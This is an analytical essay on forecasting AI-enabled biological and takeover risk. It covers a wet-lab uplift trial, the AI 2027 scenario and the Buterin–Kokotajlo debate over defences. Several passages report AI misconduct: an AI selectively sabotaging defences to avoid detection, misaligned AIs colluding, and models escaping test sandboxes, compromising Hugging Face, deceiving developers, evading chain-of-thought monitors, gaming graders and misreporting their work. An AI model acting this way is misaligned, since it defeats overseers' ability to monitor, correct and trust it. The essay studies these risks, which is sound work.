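The 1.25 percent figure assumes that AI enables half of non-experts to make a virus. We have some evidence of how far AI was from that in 2025. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a trial in which the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory with all the materials they needed. Active Site randomly assigned half to use only the internet and the other half to use AI models as well. It removed the biological safeguards from some of the models, so the trial measured how much AI could help someone who had already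 got past those safeguards.

In the internet group, 6.6 percent of participants completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2 percent in the AI group. That is about five people against four, so the trial can't show whether AI helped or hindered. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.6. A modest benefit is therefore quite possible, but the share of participants who completed all three core tasks was far below 50 percent in both groups.

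The 77 forecasters in the second study had predicted the result before they saw it.

| | Internet only | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This group overestimated AI's practical help in a laboratory, whereas most participants in the first study had underestimated AI on a written virology test. The virologists, who knew the work best, made the largest errors, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for beginners to do. The groups were small, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

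Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. A change of this size was sensible, because the trial tested only novices using models from mid-2025. Trained biologists may get more from the same advice because they can ask better questions and spot wrong answers, and AI has improved a great deal since the trial. The forecasters expected 7 percent of the AI group to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11 percent in 2030. Those forecasts could be too low, since people have often underestimated AI on other tasks.

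Parry and colleagues also asked what the risk would be if a repeat of the trial came out differently. The median answers were 0.3 percent if 5 percent of the AI group succeeded, 0.7 percent if 25 percent did, and 1.3 percent if half did. Forecasters can use these answers to combine progress in AI with progress in safeguards. If they give those three results chances of 70, 20 and 10 percent by 2028, the expected risk is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 1.3, or 0.48 percent, of which 0.18 points come from better AI.

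If both safeguards reach half coverage and nobody gets around them, 44 percent of that added risk remains, and the forecast falls to about 0.38 percent. If half of the people blocked get around them, the forecast is about 0.42 percent. The people who gave the 0.7 and 1.3 percent estimates may already have allowed for the safeguards they expected by 2028. If so, the forecaster should start from 0.48 percent and subtract only for safeguards beyond the ones they expected.

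## Checking forecasts of AI takeover

People defending against hackers or terrorists can use the same AI models as the attackers. In an AI takeover, the attackers would be AI models themselves, and people would probably need other AI models to build their defences. A forecaster who counts on those defences therefore has to consider whether the models building them would side with people or with the attackers, which is what much of the argument over *AI 2027* is about.

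### How *AI 2027* ends

In *AI 2027*, an American company called OpenBrain uses AI to build increasingly capable AI, and the story then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain slows down so that people can read its AI's reasoning, and humans keep control. In the other, it keeps racing against China, and its managers and the US government come to trust a *misaligned* AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

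In the race ending, an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world and fills prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread undetected, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

### Buterin's objection

In July 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected that this ending gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reposts his objection in full and answers it point by point. Buterin expects superhuman AI later than 2027, but he set that disagreement aside. The scenario's own chart has cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, Buterin argued,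 the second strongest can fit our buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

If Buterin is right, *AI 2027* has the same flaw as the standard run of *The Limits to Growth*, in which the danger grew but technology did not improve. He supported this objection with arguments about disease, computer security and persuasion.

Buterin estimated that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold. Instant test results could cut it threefold, because infected people would know to isolate, and a stronger immune response in the airways could cut it 1.5-fold. Together, these would cut the spread 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5), near the top of Buterin's 10- to 20-fold range. Buterin concluded that even measles would stop spreading.

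Without immunity, one measles case infects roughly 12 to 18 other people. An 18-fold cut brings that down to between 0.67 and 1, so the conclusion only just holds. After a 10-fold cut, each case would still infect 1.2 to 1.8 people, so measles would spread.

The figure of 18 also depends on each measure reaching everybody. If a measure that cuts spread fourfold reaches only 80 percent of transmission, 40 percent of transmission remains (1 − 0.8 × 0.75) instead of 25 percent. The next table shows this calculation for all three measures, for a disease in which each case would otherwise infect 15 people.

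| Share of transmission each measure reaches | Total reduction | People infected per case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 18-fold | 0.8 |
| 95% | 14-fold | 1.1 |
| 80% | 7-fold | 2.1 |
| 50% | 3-fold | 5.2 |

Even half coverage would have stopped the original strain of COVID-19, if each case infected 2.5 people. But the table assumes that the measures overlap at random. If half of all transmission is subject to all three measures and the other half to none, the total reduction is only 1.9-fold.

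The three factors can also be multiplied only if each measure works as well on the transmission left by the others as it does alone. People who isolate as soon as a test warns them can still infect their households, often at close range, where air filters help least. The measures could also fail together, since one hack might switch off both the filters and the sensors.

An intelligent attacker could also design a more contagious germ, or release it in so many places that it hardly needs to spread. Buterin answers that sensors that read the genetic sequence of unfamiliar viruses would probably detect a silent weapon before it had reached everyone. He acknowledges that an all-out biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous. But defences could deter an attack even if they couldn't stop it completely, because an AI that already has a powerful position may not risk an attack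 that is likely to fail even in part. This deterrent works only if survivors could still threaten the AI after a failed attack.

Buterin expects defenders to win in the long run on computer security. A superhuman bug-finder helps attackers most while defenders lack one. Once developers have similar tools, they can find flaws before releasing a program, or prove mathematically that its critical parts are sound. Buterin also points out that the scenario contains a hundred million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed, which should be able to write secure code.

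That argument is about how secure systems will eventually be, and a takeover could happen before then. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief and possibly temporary advantage. The slow patching of open-source software after Project Glasswing suggests people can waste much of such a window.

An AI could also make defences irrelevant by persuading people that they don't need any. Buterin proposed giving people AI assistants that run on their own devices and warn them of manipulation. Taiwan has a simple forerunner, an app that checks messages for suspicious links and rumours. A superintelligent persuader would then face a person with a slightly less intelligent adviser. Buterin doubted that everyone could have such an adviser in time, but thought it might be enough to equip the politicians, officials and programmers who make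 the main decisions.

### Who would build the defences

Kokotajlo replied that nobody independent would be left to build defences. In his picture of 2028, the leading AI companies absorb or crush their competitors, so nearly all new technology comes from AIs working towards the same unintended goals. Those AIs would sabotage any defence that threatened their plans. The adviser meant to protect officials from persuasion would have to come from OpenBrain or its Chinese rival. The rival's AI is also misaligned, and American leaders wouldn't trust the rival anyway.

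Buterin's "second-strongest AI" therefore has to meet two conditions. It must be close behind the leader, and it must be on people's side.

Kokotajlo feared that a lead of even six months would be too large. At the fourfold pace of research that *AI 2027* assumes, six months of work equals two years of ordinary progress. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how fast AI could advance, replied that a takeover and broad physical defences both take years. If the leading AI needs two years to build its factories and robots, and the defenders' AI reaches the same ability six months later, the defenders still have 18 months to prepare. This assumes that the leader doesn't use its head start to hold them back.

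Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. By that measure the position in late 2026 is fairly good, because Google's and OpenAI's best released models tied on a broad index of ability this autumn, though the companies may have stronger unreleased models. But at least one of those companies would also need an aligned AI, and Kokotajlo expected the extra work of aligning it to delay that company by more than three months.

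Kokotajlo agreed that longer timelines leave more room for defences. An audit that moves the key date from September 2027 to 2029 or later therefore also strengthens Buterin's case, if somebody uses the extra years to install filters and secure software. Kokotajlo also expected real events to be messier than the scenario, perhaps with a war instead of a single clean strike. But surviving the first strike would not be enough. France, for example, might keep its power grid running and still face a robot army built in the world's two largest economies.

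Even without sabotage, defence might not keep up. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are pessimistic about investing in defensive technology because some weapons, such as biological ones, seem much easier to build than to defend against. They want governments to prepare the means to halt AI development everywhere. Their objection to defensive technology is strong for vaccines that each target one germ, but weaker for clean air, which works against many.

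Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that AI could cause human extinction, had not yet read Buterin's essay but responded to its general idea. He pointed to some chatbot users who have developed delusions that the chatbot encouraged, often called AI-induced psychosis. If defensive AI always stays ahead, he asked, where is the AI that talks people out of these delusions, and why did nobody build it beforehand? He added that even COVID-19 did not lead governments to stop experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

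These examples are good evidence that defences don't appear automatically, though Project Glasswing shows that defenders sometimes get a new tool first. In that case a company decided who could use its model, whereas Kokotajlo worries about a model that makes such choices itself.

### Catching an AI that holds back

Davidson thought people might notice an AI sabotaging their defences. An AI company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts draw up their own list separately. If the experts found an excellent idea that the AI had left out, the company would have evidence of misalignment and could train the AI not to hold back.

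Kokotajlo doubted that this evidence would persuade anyone, because Consensus-1 could run plenty of impressive defensive projects and neglect only the ones that would stop it. He compared this to corporate governance at OpenAI. Outside experts could list many reforms that would limit the company's power, and OpenAI adopts few of them, but the public does not conclude that it is plotting something.

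The more projects an AI has to sabotage, the more likely people are to catch it. Suppose each act of sabotage has a 10 percent chance of coming to light. If the AI must sabotage 20 projects, the chance that people catch it at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. If only three projects threaten its plans, the chance is 27 percent. People can improve their odds by funding many defences that would each be sufficient, so that an AI has to sabotage them all.

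Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, thought the comparison with OpenAI understated the employees' power. If the whole company distrusted its AI and wanted defences, the effect would be large, as if the US government and most of civil society were putting pressure on OpenAI together. Kokotajlo accepted this but had imagined a company whose leaders trusted the AI and where only a few junior staff were worried. Davidson thought a company was unlikely to make the effort. They disagreed more about whether managers would look for traces of sabotage than about whether sabotage leaves any.

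Several competing AIs would not necessarily be safer than one. Finnveden expected that if all were misaligned, they might cooperate to overthrow people and divide the gains. Davidson replied that one AI could inform on the others, and that people could offer it a legally enforceable reward for doing so. Thane Ruthenis objected that people could not hold a superintelligence to its side of such a deal. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, noted that even thousands of companies would use similar training methods and data, so their AIs might go wrong in the same way.

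### Safety research in progress

Buterin's defences mostly apply after an AI has become dangerous. Safety research is meant to prevent that, and a forecaster could easily leave it out or give it too much weight.

The field is small but growing quickly. Stephen McAleese estimated that it had about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, of whom roughly 600 did technical research. That is growth of about 40 percent a year, though part of it may come from a more thorough count. At the same rate, there would be about 1,600 by late 2026. Headcount measures only the effort going into the field, and the results are mixed.

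| Test | GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier OpenAI models |
| --- | --- |
| Resisting jailbreaks | better |
| Respecting safety restrictions in OpenAI's tests | better |
| Letting monitors follow its reasoning | worse |
| Avoiding unauthorised attacks in UK government simulations | worse |

OpenAI attributes the first result to new training methods. It also found that GPT-6 Astra held out better in long sessions. The company now monitors everything such models do during development, including their *chain of thought*, the reasoning they write out before answering. A model must also pass an alignment test before OpenAI's own staff can use it.

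But the model's chain of thought has become less reliable. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model has more control over what appears there and can sometimes evade monitors under adversarial conditions. This weakens methods for detecting sabotage, even though the model behaved better on OpenAI's tests.

The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than its predecessors. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model invented identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and planted malicious code in open-source projects. The model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

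These tests measure different things, so a model can improve on one and get worse on another. The tests also change, so anyone measuring a trend has to compare scores from the same version of a test. For example, OpenAI (2026) updated some of its alignment tests and published new results some weeks after releasing the model.

Forecasters will find it hardest to estimate the chance that current safety methods will work on an AI much more capable than its makers. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes equally rigorous cases for AI as a goal the company has not yet reached. A forecaster can count better jailbreak resistance as already working, but a reliable way to align superhuman AI still depends on new discoveries, as an AIDS vaccine did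 in 1984.

### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of the isolated systems where the company was testing their hacking skills with reduced safeguards. They compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, as well as systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety.

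Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the delay perhaps the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber risks. OpenAI stopped certain training for two weeks, held back some larger runs for longer, and restarted the main run on 28 August under stricter rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough and that it did not need to slow down.

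A month later, on 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model completed difficult tasks better than its predecessors but was less honest about what it had or hadn't done and more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

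Testing revealed the problem before the public had the model. OpenAI cancelled the launch at some commercial cost, on the eve of its developer conference and while some customers were promising to switch to Anthropic. A forecaster who had assumed that commercial pressure always wins would have been wrong.

The decision is much weaker evidence about a takeover. As Jackson points out, OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same base model, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. In *AI 2027*, the dangerous AI does its most important work inside the company, so withholding it from customers would not help. The summer pause in training and the new test before internal use are more relevant because they apply while a model is still inside the company.

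OpenAI also had test results that its staff could understand. An AI that behaved well whenever it detected a test would have passed. The cancelled release is therefore evidence that one company acts on clear failures, but almost no evidence of how it would respond to ambiguous ones.

Jackson mainly argues that no private company should decide whether a potentially dangerous model is safe enough to release, and that governments should be able to assess models and make that decision. One reason is that OpenAI's rivals, including Anthropic, Google, SpaceXAI and Meta, may not show the same restraint. If OpenAI and these four each found the same dangerous behaviour, and each independently had an 80 percent chance of stopping, all five would stop in only 33 percent of cases. Their choices are probably linked, though, and one company's restraint could either shame the others into following or give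 them a reason to overtake it.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes a limit on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which would bind others as well as OpenAI. Such a limit would matter far more than a cancelled release, but forecasters should treat it as only a proposal for now.

### A gap between 20 and 0.12 percent

People who disagree about AI takeover expect different amounts of this kind of response. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics study each other's arguments for eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports their median answers.

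| | Concerned group | Sceptics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI exceeds people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year in which AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| AI does severe harm within a thousand years | 40% | 30% |

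The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. They also agreed that very capable AI was coming. Rosenberg and colleagues identified four main sources of disagreement: how soon AI will far exceed people in every relevant area, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society will respond.

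The study did not measure how much each of these contributes, but we can get a sense of it by assuming that a catastrophe requires all four to go badly and that each group gave all four the same probability. The concerned group would then put each at about 67 percent (0.67⁴ is about 0.20) and the sceptics at about 19 percent. Fairly ordinary disagreements at four steps would therefore produce overall probabilities that differ by a factor of more than 160.

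If the concerned group adopted the sceptics' view of society's response and changed nothing else, its estimate would fall from 20 to about 5.6 percent. If the sceptics instead adopted the concerned group's view, their estimate would rise from 0.12 to about 0.43 percent. On these assumptions, either change would move one group's forecast by a factor of about 3.6 and still leave the two forecasts far apart.

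The groups also looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would bring them closer together. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but learning the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap on average. The sceptics mostly distrusted long theoretical arguments but said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds. OpenAI's summer incident was a related demonstration, so it would be worth asking both groups again.

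Neither group was a random sample. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and other members of the effective altruism movement recommended the concerned experts. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, and superforecasters have since been among those who most underestimated AI progress. This is a reason to doubt their sense of timing more than their view of how society responds.

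### Normal technology, or takeover within three years

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argue in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that we should expect society to cope with AI. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world over decades. New methods may appear quickly, but companies need time to turn them into products, and people and institutions need longer to reorganise around them. Safety rules slow adoption further in dangerous uses.

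On this view, an AI would have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone gave it real power, so a badly misaligned one would be caught early. Even if an AI's goals were imperfect, people could also limit the damage by restricting its access, monitoring it and building in ways to stop it. According to the essay, institutions would respond in these ways as a matter of course.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, takes nearly the opposite view. In November 2026 he told the audience of the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, Forbes Australia reported. He is concerned that training rewards models for getting high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

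The report gives no number for "high", and the statement doesn't specify what Christiano assumes people will do in the meantime. In 2023 Christiano gave separate estimates with and without efforts to prevent a takeover. A similar pair of estimates now would be more useful than the single phrase.

Recent evidence supports each side on different points. AI has advanced much faster than most people forecast, but its effect on output and employment is still small, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But slow adoption in the wider economy protects people less if the danger starts inside an AI company, as it did when OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test.

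The summer's failures appeared early and did little damage, which fits "AI as Normal Technology". But a model that has learned to game its grading looks better on tests than it is, and GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than earlier models' reasoning. The early warnings that Narayanan and Kapoor count on could therefore become rarer as the danger grows.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody should base policy on probabilities of AI takeover. They point out that no past event resembles a takeover and no accepted theory predicts one, so forecasters can only guess. We also cannot identify the better guessers from their record, because scoring rules barely penalise people who exaggerate very small risks. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the scores to expose someone who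 never gives a probability below 1 percent.

That figure is so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, most of them about fairly common events. If both answered the same questions, and each event had a true chance below 1 percent, about a thousand questions would usually be enough. We would still learn little from such a test about skill in forecasting an AI takeover. Their criticism is a good reason to distrust any single estimate of the risk, but a government that ignores these estimates still has to judge the risk to decide how much to spend on safety.

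### Speed, visible failures and shared weaknesses

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) suggests making forecasts of AI takeover less vague by separating four steps: the initial failure, its spread, the failure of people's attempts to stop it, and the loss of any chance of recovery. Each step needs its own evidence. A model that attacks targets in a simulation is evidence for the initial failure, but it doesn't show whether people could stop a real attack or recover from it.

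Speed affects nearly every step, because it determines which responses can finish in time. Installing air filters in most buildings would take many years even with determined governments, while a company can pause training within days. If AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months, only the fast responses can finish in time. Sienicki and Sienicki note that control can remain adequate even if AI improves faster than people's means of controlling it, as long as the initial margin was large enough.

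People respond mostly to harm they can see, so it matters whether failures are visible and recoverable. OpenAI tightened its rules after a visible, recoverable incident, but a slow loss of control might be neither. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people could hand over more and more decisions to AI until they could not realistically take them back, without any disaster to prompt a response.

Defences that share a weakness can all fail at once. An air filter with a simple mechanical switch does not depend on any AI's loyalty, but an AI monitor may have the same faults as the model it watches if the same company trained both on the same data. A forecaster should count such a monitor as much less than a separate layer of defence.

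Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 30 percent chance that the leading AI is misaligned and attempts a takeover. The attempt succeeds 90 percent of the time if nobody independent can resist, and 40 percent of the time if capable and trustworthy defenders exist.

| Chance that such defenders exist | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 85% | 26% |
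| 50% | 65% | 20% |
| 90% | 45% | 14% |

Kokotajlo's picture of 2028 corresponds to the top row and Buterin's to the bottom one. Even if they agreed on everything else, their risk estimates would differ by a factor of nearly two. Safety research aims to lower the 30 percent. If visible early failures led companies to halve it, the risk in the top row would fall to 13 percent, about the same reduction as moving from Kokotajlo's row to Buterin's.

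Several developments in the next year or two would help a forecaster choose among such numbers. The risk should go down if the leading companies stay within a few months of each other, if at least one can show that its alignment tests catch planted faults, and if governments start buying defences that work without AI. It should go up if one company pulls far ahead, if models' reasoning keeps getting harder to monitor, or if a company finds a failure like GPT-6.1 Astra's and releases the model anyway.
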